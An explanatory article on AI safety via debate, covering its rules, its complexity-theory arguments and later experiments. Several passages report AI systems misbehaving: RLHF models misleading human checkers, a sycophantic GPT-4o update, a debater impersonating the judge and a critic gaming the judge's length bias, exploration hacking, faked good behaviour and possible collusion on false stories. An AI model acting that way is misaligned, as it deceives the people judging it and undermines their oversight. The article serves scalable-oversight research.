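# AI safety via debate: the 2018 proposal and its complexity-theory argument

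## The debate game and the claim it rests on

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems in which two of them argue over a question and a human judge decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI, as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They supported it with a theorem and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. According to the theorem, a judge with little computing power can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers have since changed the rules considerably, but most versions still rely on the same assumption, that lying is a losing strategy against an equally capable opponent.

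### Where human ratings run out

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good output from bad. OpenAI's announcement of its paper *AI safety via debate* (2018) mentions two agents whose behavior a person would struggle to judge by watching, one working in computer security and the other coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

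When raters can't tell whether an answer is right, training rewards answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes (e.g. three to ten) to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Expertise only partly solves this problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted.

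OpenAI encountered the problem in a commercial product in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal.

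Irving and colleagues sort tasks into three levels by what a person can contribute. At the first level, people can do the task themselves, such as labelling a photograph or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and an AI system can learn by imitating them. At the second, people can't do the task but can check the result. For example, they can't control a simulated robot joint by joint to make it do a backflip, but they can see whether it lands, so the system can learn from their ratings. At the third and hardest level, people can't check the result unaided, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong in some subtle way and need criticism in turn, and the full series of these exchanges is a debate.

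### The rules

1. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing", and nobody needs to know the right answer in advance.

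The system trains by self-play, practising against itself, typically with one network in both roles. At the start both sides argue more or less at random, so Alice needs to be only slightly better than random to win. As she improves, Bob has to improve too. Google DeepMind's Go programs became superhuman in this way. The imagined end point is optimal play, where both debaters make the best possible statement at every turn. A slightly more general idea is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither debater could win more often by changing only its own.

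Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and answer without a debate. During training, Alice earned nothing for an answer that Bob could refute, so a well-trained Alice opens with one she could defend. Skipping the debate assumes that she behaves in use as she did in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Irving, doesn't rely on that assumption. Under its plan, debates and retraining continue for as long as the system is in use, because unfamiliar questions, or a system that had only faked good behaviour, could undo what training achieved.

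### Alaska, Bali and the tree of arguments

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether a better place exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of that and now leans towards Alice. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater resigns because it doesn't expect anything else it could say to change the judge's mind. The debate shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt certain after "Bali" and certain of the opposite one statement later.

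A debate of two statements is enough to find the best destination in the world if the judge can reliably compare just the two destinations named. If Alice names anything less than the best, Bob names something better and wins, so her only safe opening is the best destination.

Suppose Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" She would lose the debate even if Hawaii were the best choice, because she had already answered Alaska and Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule, called precommitment, requires a debater to state its answer at the start and not change it later. Without it, Bob would have to refute every place Alice might switch to, and no short debate could cover them all. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the lying debater did much better when it could adapt its story during the debate.

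Bob also needs to find only one flaw in his opponent's argument. He can ignore nine good points and attack the tenth, whereas a speaker in competitive debating is penalized for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unnatural, and may still believe an emotionally moving point after the other debater has shown that whoever made it misled them on another. The rule also suits chains of reasoning better than arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence. For the latter, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point counts against them only if they overstated their confidence in it.

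The full justification of an answer is a tree containing every argument, every reply to it and every reply to that. With ten possible statements at each turn and six turns, the tree contains a million different debates, and the judge reads only one. That debate can represent the rest because at every turn Bob chose the attack he thought most damaging and Alice chose her best defence. If Alice survives Bob's best line of attack, his others would presumably have gone no better. This inference depends on the players' skill. If Bob never thought of the passport, the judge learns very little from the debate.

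Go works the same way. Only someone roughly as strong as DeepMind's program AlphaZero can assess a move it recommends. But a second copy can play the best reply, the first can answer that, and at the end of the game a novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues regard AlphaZero as a debate system with the rules of Go as the judge, and its success is a large part of why they are confident in debate. The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is. Kovařík and Carey, who also treat zero-sum games as debates about who wins in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), concede that few problems take that form. The bigger difference is probably the judge, because the rules of Go always give the right verdict and players can't influence them.

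### The central claim and three hopes

Everything so far depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder for a debater to lie than for its opponent to refute the lie.

"AI safety via debate" uses a simple game to show why one might believe the claim. Two players see a photograph, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Alice truthfully says it's a cat and marks a small rectangle centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for dog, has to explain the green, so he says it's a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit everything around them, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. When OpenAI's staff tried the game informally, the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how quickly the judge could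 ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

A photograph is an easy case, though, because the dispute always ends at a pixel that a debater can reveal. Within months of the proposal, Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Later work also found obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. The PSPACE theorem doesn't resolve these problems, since it assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. *AI safety via debate* itself treats the claim as something to test in each setting.

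If the claim is true, they hope for three more things:

- In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
- Ordinary training methods can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it.
- Debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

The hope for honest equilibria is the best supported. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if judges always vote against a debater caught in a lie, and if lies are easier to refute than truths under optimal debate, then an optimal debater never lies. This argument is sound for optimal play, but no real system plays optimally. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to equilibrium will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

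Critics may worry that a network trained to debate must use some of its capacity to learn to argue, and so ends up weaker than a rival trained only to answer. *AI safety via debate* replies that debate doesn't restrict the network's design, and that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. It adds that perhaps we shouldn't want an answer nobody can explain. These replies don't show that the loss of capability is small. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that debate uses more computation than training a system to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might win out.

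All four statements were assumptions in 2018, and the ones about equilibria were still assumptions seven years later. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer would still have to defend the claims that training has come close to an equilibrium and that a system at such an equilibrium gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. They judge that nobody can yet make a strong case from the sketch. One gap they stress is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn reward so that training can't reinforce it. Training might then appear to have finished while still far from an equilibrium.

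### Does rewarding persuasion train deception?

Rewarding an AI system for being convincing sounds a lot like rewarding it for deception, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. They reply first that nobody orders a debater to lie. Unlike a barrister, who has to argue the client's side, Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Second, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but concluded that this would make things worse because, without an independent definition of honesty, the pair could collect the reward by agreeing on a consistent false story. Finally, they note that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach systems to fool their reward functions.

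That last point is true but not very reassuring. Being free to tell the truth also doesn't give a debater a reason to do so. That reason has to come from the opponent, and whether the opponent can expose a lie to this particular judge depends again on the central claim.

There is some evidence that an opponent helps. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, while training them to persuade with no opponent did not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the deception worry more closely in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model to play both Alice, who solves mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticises the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When Alice trained without Bob, she learned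 to insert commentary impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did so almost every time. She did not learn to do this when Bob was in the game.

The researchers instructed Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and nitpicked the wording of problems, just like a Bob instructed to attack. In preliminary runs with no cap on the length of his critiques, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text, so the researchers had to limit him to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to manipulate the judge unless the designers constrain them.

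Part of this comes from the rewards. Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice didn't get, so when Alice was right, he could increase it only by misleading the judge. The 2018 rules let Bob give the same answer as Alice, which removes some of the pressure to mislead, but one of them still has to lose. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal went further in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) by letting the critic agree or disagree and letting both sides win or lose together. Debate helped the judge in three of five model pairings, the ones where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. But the study involved no training, so its result can't show whether such a critic would stay honest under pressure to win.

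A debater who exposes a lie also benefits only if the judge listens. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the latest test with people, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

### Can training settle down?

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training might not keep debaters honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to spot lies, then lose the ability to spot lies because neither is telling any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

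A debater trained by self-play may forget how to catch a liar. A known remedy is to keep old versions of the system as opponents, so that such a debater soon meets a liar again. The first AlphaGo trained against a pool of its earlier versions, and its successors did well without one. "AI safety via debate" offers this only as encouragement, because no theory was known that explained why self-play should converge stably on optimal play, in debate or anywhere else.

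Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice until about 40% of the way through. After that, the win rates were fairly steady, with no clear cycling. This is encouraging for stability, but the team had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and comparing only nearby versions could miss a slow cycle. The stable version of Bob also nitpicked and rarely conceded, so in this case training did not settle on honesty as the 2018 proposal had hoped.

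## How a weak judge can settle a much harder question

The PSPACE theorem sets aside the problems of training by assuming that both debaters already play perfectly and can compute anything. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, an algorithm that reads a text and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. An algorithm whose running time doubles with each extra digit of input doesn't qualify.

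### From P to PSPACE

With no debaters, H has to answer the question q alone. The yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer form the class P.

If Alice can make one statement, x, before H decides, she can supply evidence that H could never have found. The theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but once Alice lists the names, H only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Questions like this, where a yes answer has a proof that H can check quickly, form the class NP. The answer to such a question q is yes exactly when ∃x H(q,x) = 1, where ∃x means "there is an x". Irving and colleagues compare P to training by imitation and NP to training on people's ratings.

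If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs an x that wins against every reply. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q,x,y) = 1, where ∀y means "for all y". The two-statement holiday debate has this form, because Alice needs a destination that no rival destination beats. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems Σ₂P, and a third statement gives Σ₃P. Together, the classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy.

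Theorem 1 of *AI safety via debate* shows that optimal play in a debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem and a number of turns that can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps but have a state small enough to write down.

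The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...), with polynomially many alternations. If Alice chooses the ∃ statements, Bob chooses the ∀ statements, and H is the judge, then Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

The argument depends mostly on the textbook result, which can be illustrated with a program that has 1,000 bits of memory. Such a program has at most 2^1000 possible states. If it ever stops, it stops within that many steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and loop forever. Suppose Alice says the program ends with "yes". She writes down the contents of its memory at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. Alice then gives the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After about 1,000 rounds, they disagree about a single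 step of the program, which H can check.

Debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE either, because a computer can determine the winner by exploring the tree of possible debates one line at a time, reusing the same memory for each line. Irving and colleagues therefore write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Counting primes by checking one number

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 16. The right answer is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice says seven. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. In the table, [8,16) means the numbers from 8 up to but not including 16.

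| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,16) | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | [8,16) |
| [8,16) | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | [12,16) |
| [12,16) | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | [14,16) |
| [14,16) | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but she would still have had to make a false claim about some number. If she had said six, the correct total, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct claim.

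The judge does four small additions and one final check, and never counts the primes. For a range of 2^100 numbers (about 10^30), the debate needs about 100 halvings, but the judge still tests only one number for primality, which takes polynomial time.

The debaters must do much more work than the judge. To know which half is false, Bob needs the true counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues knew of in 2018 would take very roughly 2^50 steps (about a thousand trillion) for this range. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the number of steps doesn't affect its result.

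The argument also assumes optimal play and a judge who is right about the final step. The last assumption is stronger than it looks, because a liar can choose where the debate ends. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it's 7 × 13). Alice can overstate the total by one and, at each split, put the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob has to keep challenging the half with the false count until only 91 is left, and the judge then rules for Alice. Even if the judge were wrong about only one number in a billion, Alice would have around 10^21 such numbers to choose from in the larger range.

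The example also depends on addition. If a total is false, at least one of its parts must be false, so Bob always has something to attack. Irving and colleagues note that the procedure works perfectly when considerations combine through a simple operation like this one, but may not work for judgements in general. Even simulation causes trouble when it involves chance, because Alice could pick random events that make each step look plausible but the final outcome extremely unlikely, leaving Bob no single step to challenge. Making the random numbers part of the question fixes the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

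Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, at least in principle, the judge's weakness need not limit what a model can learn in training.

### Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P

Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, since a program that runs for a short time can't use much memory. Whether PSPACE contains anything more is an open problem, and Quanta Magazine (2025) called the relationship between P and PSPACE one of the central questions of complexity theory. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm could in theory answer every question that debate can, without any debaters. If NP equalled PSPACE, one debater offering one proof would be enough.

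AI-generated mathematics came close to this question in 2026 but didn't settle it. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the 372 solved problems OpenAI released in October brought us no closer to resolving P versus NP. In November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), we still don't know whether polynomial-time algorithms can compute the functions in #P, which covers counting problems like the one about primes. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that #P is strictly smaller than PSPACE. That is probably true, but proving it would also prove that P and PSPACE differ, and no such proof is known.

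On 3 December Fortnow described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. P = PSPACE would imply P = NP, so nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are equal either. Fortnow firmly believes that P ≠ NP, which would make PSPACE larger than P, but he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

Most theorists believe that P ≠ PSPACE, though there is some reason to be careful with common views about hardness. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for a standard NP problem must be. The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial, so it does not refute P ≠ NP. Even if P did equal PSPACE, the algorithm that showed it might be too slow to use, and debate could then still save a real judge a lot of work.

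### Why there are two debaters

The mathematics behind Theorem 1 dates from 1981, when Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published their work on alternating machines. These are theoretical computers that switch between two kinds of step, one that succeeds if at least one choice succeeds and one that succeeds only if every choice does. The three showed that alternating machines running in polynomial time decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Debate gives one kind of step to Alice and the other to Bob.

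PSPACE can also be defined by recursion, and that definition matches a method called amplification. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Irving and colleagues devised debate while trying to understand amplification, and they expect the two to have similar power. But amplification needs a person who can think of the right subquestions, while in debate Bob finds the weak point.

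More surprisingly, one debater is enough to reach PSPACE. Papers on proofs call a debater a prover and the judge a verifier. IP is the class of questions that a single untrusted prover can settle for a polynomial-time verifier who asks random questions. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE in a 1992 paper. Roughly, the verifier turns the question into a claim about polynomials and asks about them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who starts with a lie will almost certainly end up claiming a false value, which the verifier can catch by calculating the correct value itself.

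To calculate that value, the verifier needs the whole computation written out as a formula, and no one has a formula for human judgement. Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be opened. Shamir's proof doesn't work when the computation uses an oracle, and no other proof could make the result hold for every oracle. Without oracles, a single prover can prove anything a quantum computer can work out quickly, but Fortnow's October post describes an oracle, constructed by Adam Bouland and colleagues, that leaves a single prover unable to prove some of these things.

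Debate still works when human judgement is a black box, because the halving argument uses only the box's answers. Suppose Alice falsely claims that an odd number of a million human judgements came out "yes". She states whether the number is odd or even in each half, Bob picks the false statement, and after 20 halvings they disagree about one judgement. The judge can check that judgement by consulting a person once. Without Bob, the judge would have to repeat all million judgements, because a single wrong one reverses the result. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that, because some computations are this sensitive, no efficient single-prover method works for all black boxes.

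In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for cases where one prover is enough. They want to avoid debate because it needs two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Their first case is a computation whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

Suppose a conclusion rests on a million human judgements and holds unless more than 1% of them are wrong. Alice first commits to a complete list of the questions and answers, using a cryptographic fingerprint that stops her from changing it later. She then proves that the list leads to her conclusion. The judge picks entries at random and puts those questions to a person. If more than 1% of the answers were false, 300 checks would expose at least one about 95% of the time. The same number of checks would be enough for a list of a billion. This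 version is secure only against a prover who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but these take more rounds and usually require asking people more questions.

They argue that tasks relying on human judgement should tolerate errors anyway, because people make them, and that taking a majority vote among several people can help. This seems right for something like an overall rating of quality, but less so for their opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. A spot check would usually miss one bad clause in a thousand, while Bob could point to it.

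The second case is a black box that computes a low-degree polynomial. The judge needs to query it only once, at a random point, for the same reason that Shamir's method works. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person's judgement.

### Cross-examination

In the halving argument, Alice must write down the state of the computation at its midpoint. If the state is too big for the judge to read, she can only describe it loosely, which lets her change her meaning later.

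*Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this happening with human debaters arguing over physics puzzles. In one debate, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent doubts that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater uses "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, which makes the claim true. If the opponent doubts that the water spills, the dishonest debater uses "the iceberg" to include the air. An honest debater could explain the trick, but not reliably within a limit of a few hundred characters.

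The paper's remedy is cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from just after she made her claim, and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so its answer can't depend on which part of the argument Bob plans to attack. If it says "only the ice", Bob attacks the claim that the water spills. If it says "ice and air", he attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

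The same move handles computations whose states are too big to write down. Bob asks separate copies of Alice about single bits of the state at any point in the computation. If the copies answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed to the computation's whole history, and Bob can find a false step in it. Barnes and colleagues find that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Around 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had already proved that a verifier who questions several provers separately can decide everything in NEXP.

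Unlike Theorem 1, this stronger result gives a gain over a judge working alone that doesn't depend on an open problem, because theorists proved long ago that NEXP is larger than both P and NP. But the debaters must be even more capable, since they now need to know every bit of an exponentially large history. Bob also has to predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume he can because the two debaters are copies of each other, but two copies defending different answers might well think about different things.

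### How little the judge has to read

Even a polynomial-time judge might have to read a very long transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. The paper proves that a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, is enough for everything that efficient debate can decide. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short hint that depends only on the question's length.

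The method is another form of cross-examination, with the written record in place of the frozen copies. After Alice and Bob debate, the judge would normally run an algorithm on the transcript to decide who won. Instead, Alice writes out every step of that algorithm as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob either accepts her result or names one gate where he says she made a mistake. The judge reads which gate Bob named and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Naming one of a million gates takes 20 bits and the values take three, so the judge reads 23 bits.

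The judge can't do much better than this. The value of each bit it reads determines which of two places it looks next, so a judge that reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ places it could ever look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which takes at least log₂ n reads. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs only around 20 reads to settle a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is closer to the minimum than to the upper limit their method guarantees, which depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit had as many gates as the square of the question's length, the judge would read 43 bits, which is still tiny. But each read in the model is one bit of a logic circuit, and a person deciding whether a sentence is misleading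 does something much harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how consulting human judgement would change the total, and whether so little reading is enough when the debaters' own computing power is limited.

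## What an honest debater with limited computing power can do

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob can always find Alice's false statement, however much computing this takes. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a liar can try to win by making the flaw in an argument too hard to find.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose someone multiplies two large secret primes to get a 617-digit number N, and Alice claims that N is prime. Bob knows she's wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that N has factors, though not what they are. Alice defends her claim by dividing the numbers between 1 and N into intervals and stating that no interval contains a factor. At least one of these statements is false, but neither Bob nor Alice can tell which. If either of them could always tell which half of a range contains a factor, they could halve the range about 2,000 times and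 find a factor of N, which RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). The judge can't solve it by believing Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a sound argument. Bob's case rests on a proof that the Miller–Rabin test works, and Alice can reply that some step of that proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Either way, the judge sees a long argument in which almost any step that anyone checks is fine.

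Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime example to defeat a real debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors. They were more worried by their experiments with people debating physics puzzles, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. After enough repetitions, it has many plausible statements, some of them false, and it doesn't need to know which ones. Honest arguments looked fairly similar. Two of them already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest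 debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify. For polynomial-time debaters, these conclusions are answers to questions in MA, whose yes answers have proofs that a fast algorithm with access to random numbers can check. As far as anyone knows, MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

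### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, work within this limit and ask how little human judgement a debate needs. Suppose a program takes T steps to answer a question, and some of those steps require human judgement. A debate about the answer is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge does far less work than it would take to run the program. Ideally, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

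The debate must also have two guarantees. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, which is more than a half, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of convincing the judge to at most s, which is less than a half, whatever she does. Only the dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power. These definitions make it possible to prove, for a particular set of rules, the 2018 proposal's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

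In the 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a debater who consults the human-judgement oracle is predicting what a person would say, and the theory assumes that these predictions are accurate. When the judge consults the oracle, an actual person answers, so only the judge's questions take human time.

The simplest protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question:

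1. Alice runs the program and writes out all T steps.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, asks a person at most one question, and rules on the step.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong. Bob finds the error by running the program himself and comparing his steps with hers. For a program with a million steps, each debater does roughly a million steps of work and the judge checks one. Bob can't get stuck as he did with the factors of N, because he has time to check every step.

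The protocol uses cross-examination only to let the judge skip the rest of the transcript. The halving game from the PSPACE theorem works without it. A real Bob could not do the computation that game required when the program ran for 2^1000 steps, but if the program runs for a million steps, he needs only about a million steps himself.

Alice can also propose the solution herself. She might write a plan with a justification for each part, and the program then checks the justifications and carries out the plan. The theorem counts only the work of defending a plan Alice already has, so it doesn't guarantee that she can find a good one.

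### When people's answers vary

People don't always agree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The 2018 proposal had no natural protocol for computations that involve chance, because Alice could rig the random events. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by not letting her choose them. Each step now works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a yes. If the step calls for a human judgement, this is how likely she thinks a person is to say yes.
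2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the entry is a yes.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.

For example, suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 and the debaters pick the numbers 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the entry is a yes. If either debater picks at random, the result is random and the other can't control it. Alice can still lie about the probability, but Bob can make his own prediction and compare it with hers.

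When Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the disputed question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the outcome.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who asks for a meta-analysis, a combined analysis of existing studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It should include only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters need to check only that study, not the rest of the meta-analysis, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

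Neither Bob nor the judge can detect a tiny error in one probability, but thousands of tiny errors might change the result. The theorem therefore requires the program to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of a yes changes by at most ε for every question, the probability that the program outputs yes changes by less than K × ε.

A program that needs 1,000 people in a row to say yes has a very large K. It succeeds about 90% of the time if each person says yes with probability 99.99%, but only about 37% of the time if that probability drops to 99.9%. A majority vote among 1,000 people who each have a 90% chance of saying yes is much less sensitive to such changes, because that chance would have to fall to around 50% before the result was in doubt.

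The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², regardless of T, so debate saves work only if K² is well below T. If the program would output yes more than two thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it would output yes less than a third of the time, an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of winning to 2/5. These margins are thin, but the majority result of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

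The printed protocol uses very large constants. It sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge draw 192 × d² × ln 100 samples when Bob stops the debate. For K = 1, this is 192 × 150² × 4.6, or about 20 million human judgements of a single step, which is far too many to collect for one caffeine study. The constants are so large partly because the judge has to estimate a probability to within about 1/1,200. The paper states its theorem only up to constant factors, and these values seem chosen to make the proof work rather than to guide developers.

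The team also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version has different constants, and the team advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the correctness of the protocol and measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

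### The price of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that people could check. This suits the meta-analysis, where the researcher would want a record of every decision anyway, but it works much less well for an AI system's intuitions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, describes a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. Justifying the rule to a person might take about as many steps as there are items in the data.

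Expanding only the disputed part of an argument keeps it shorter but brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. If Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full version has a million. If Bob chooses one of the first 1,000 steps and Alice explains only that one, the total is 2,000, but Bob has to know which step is wrong before he sees it explained.

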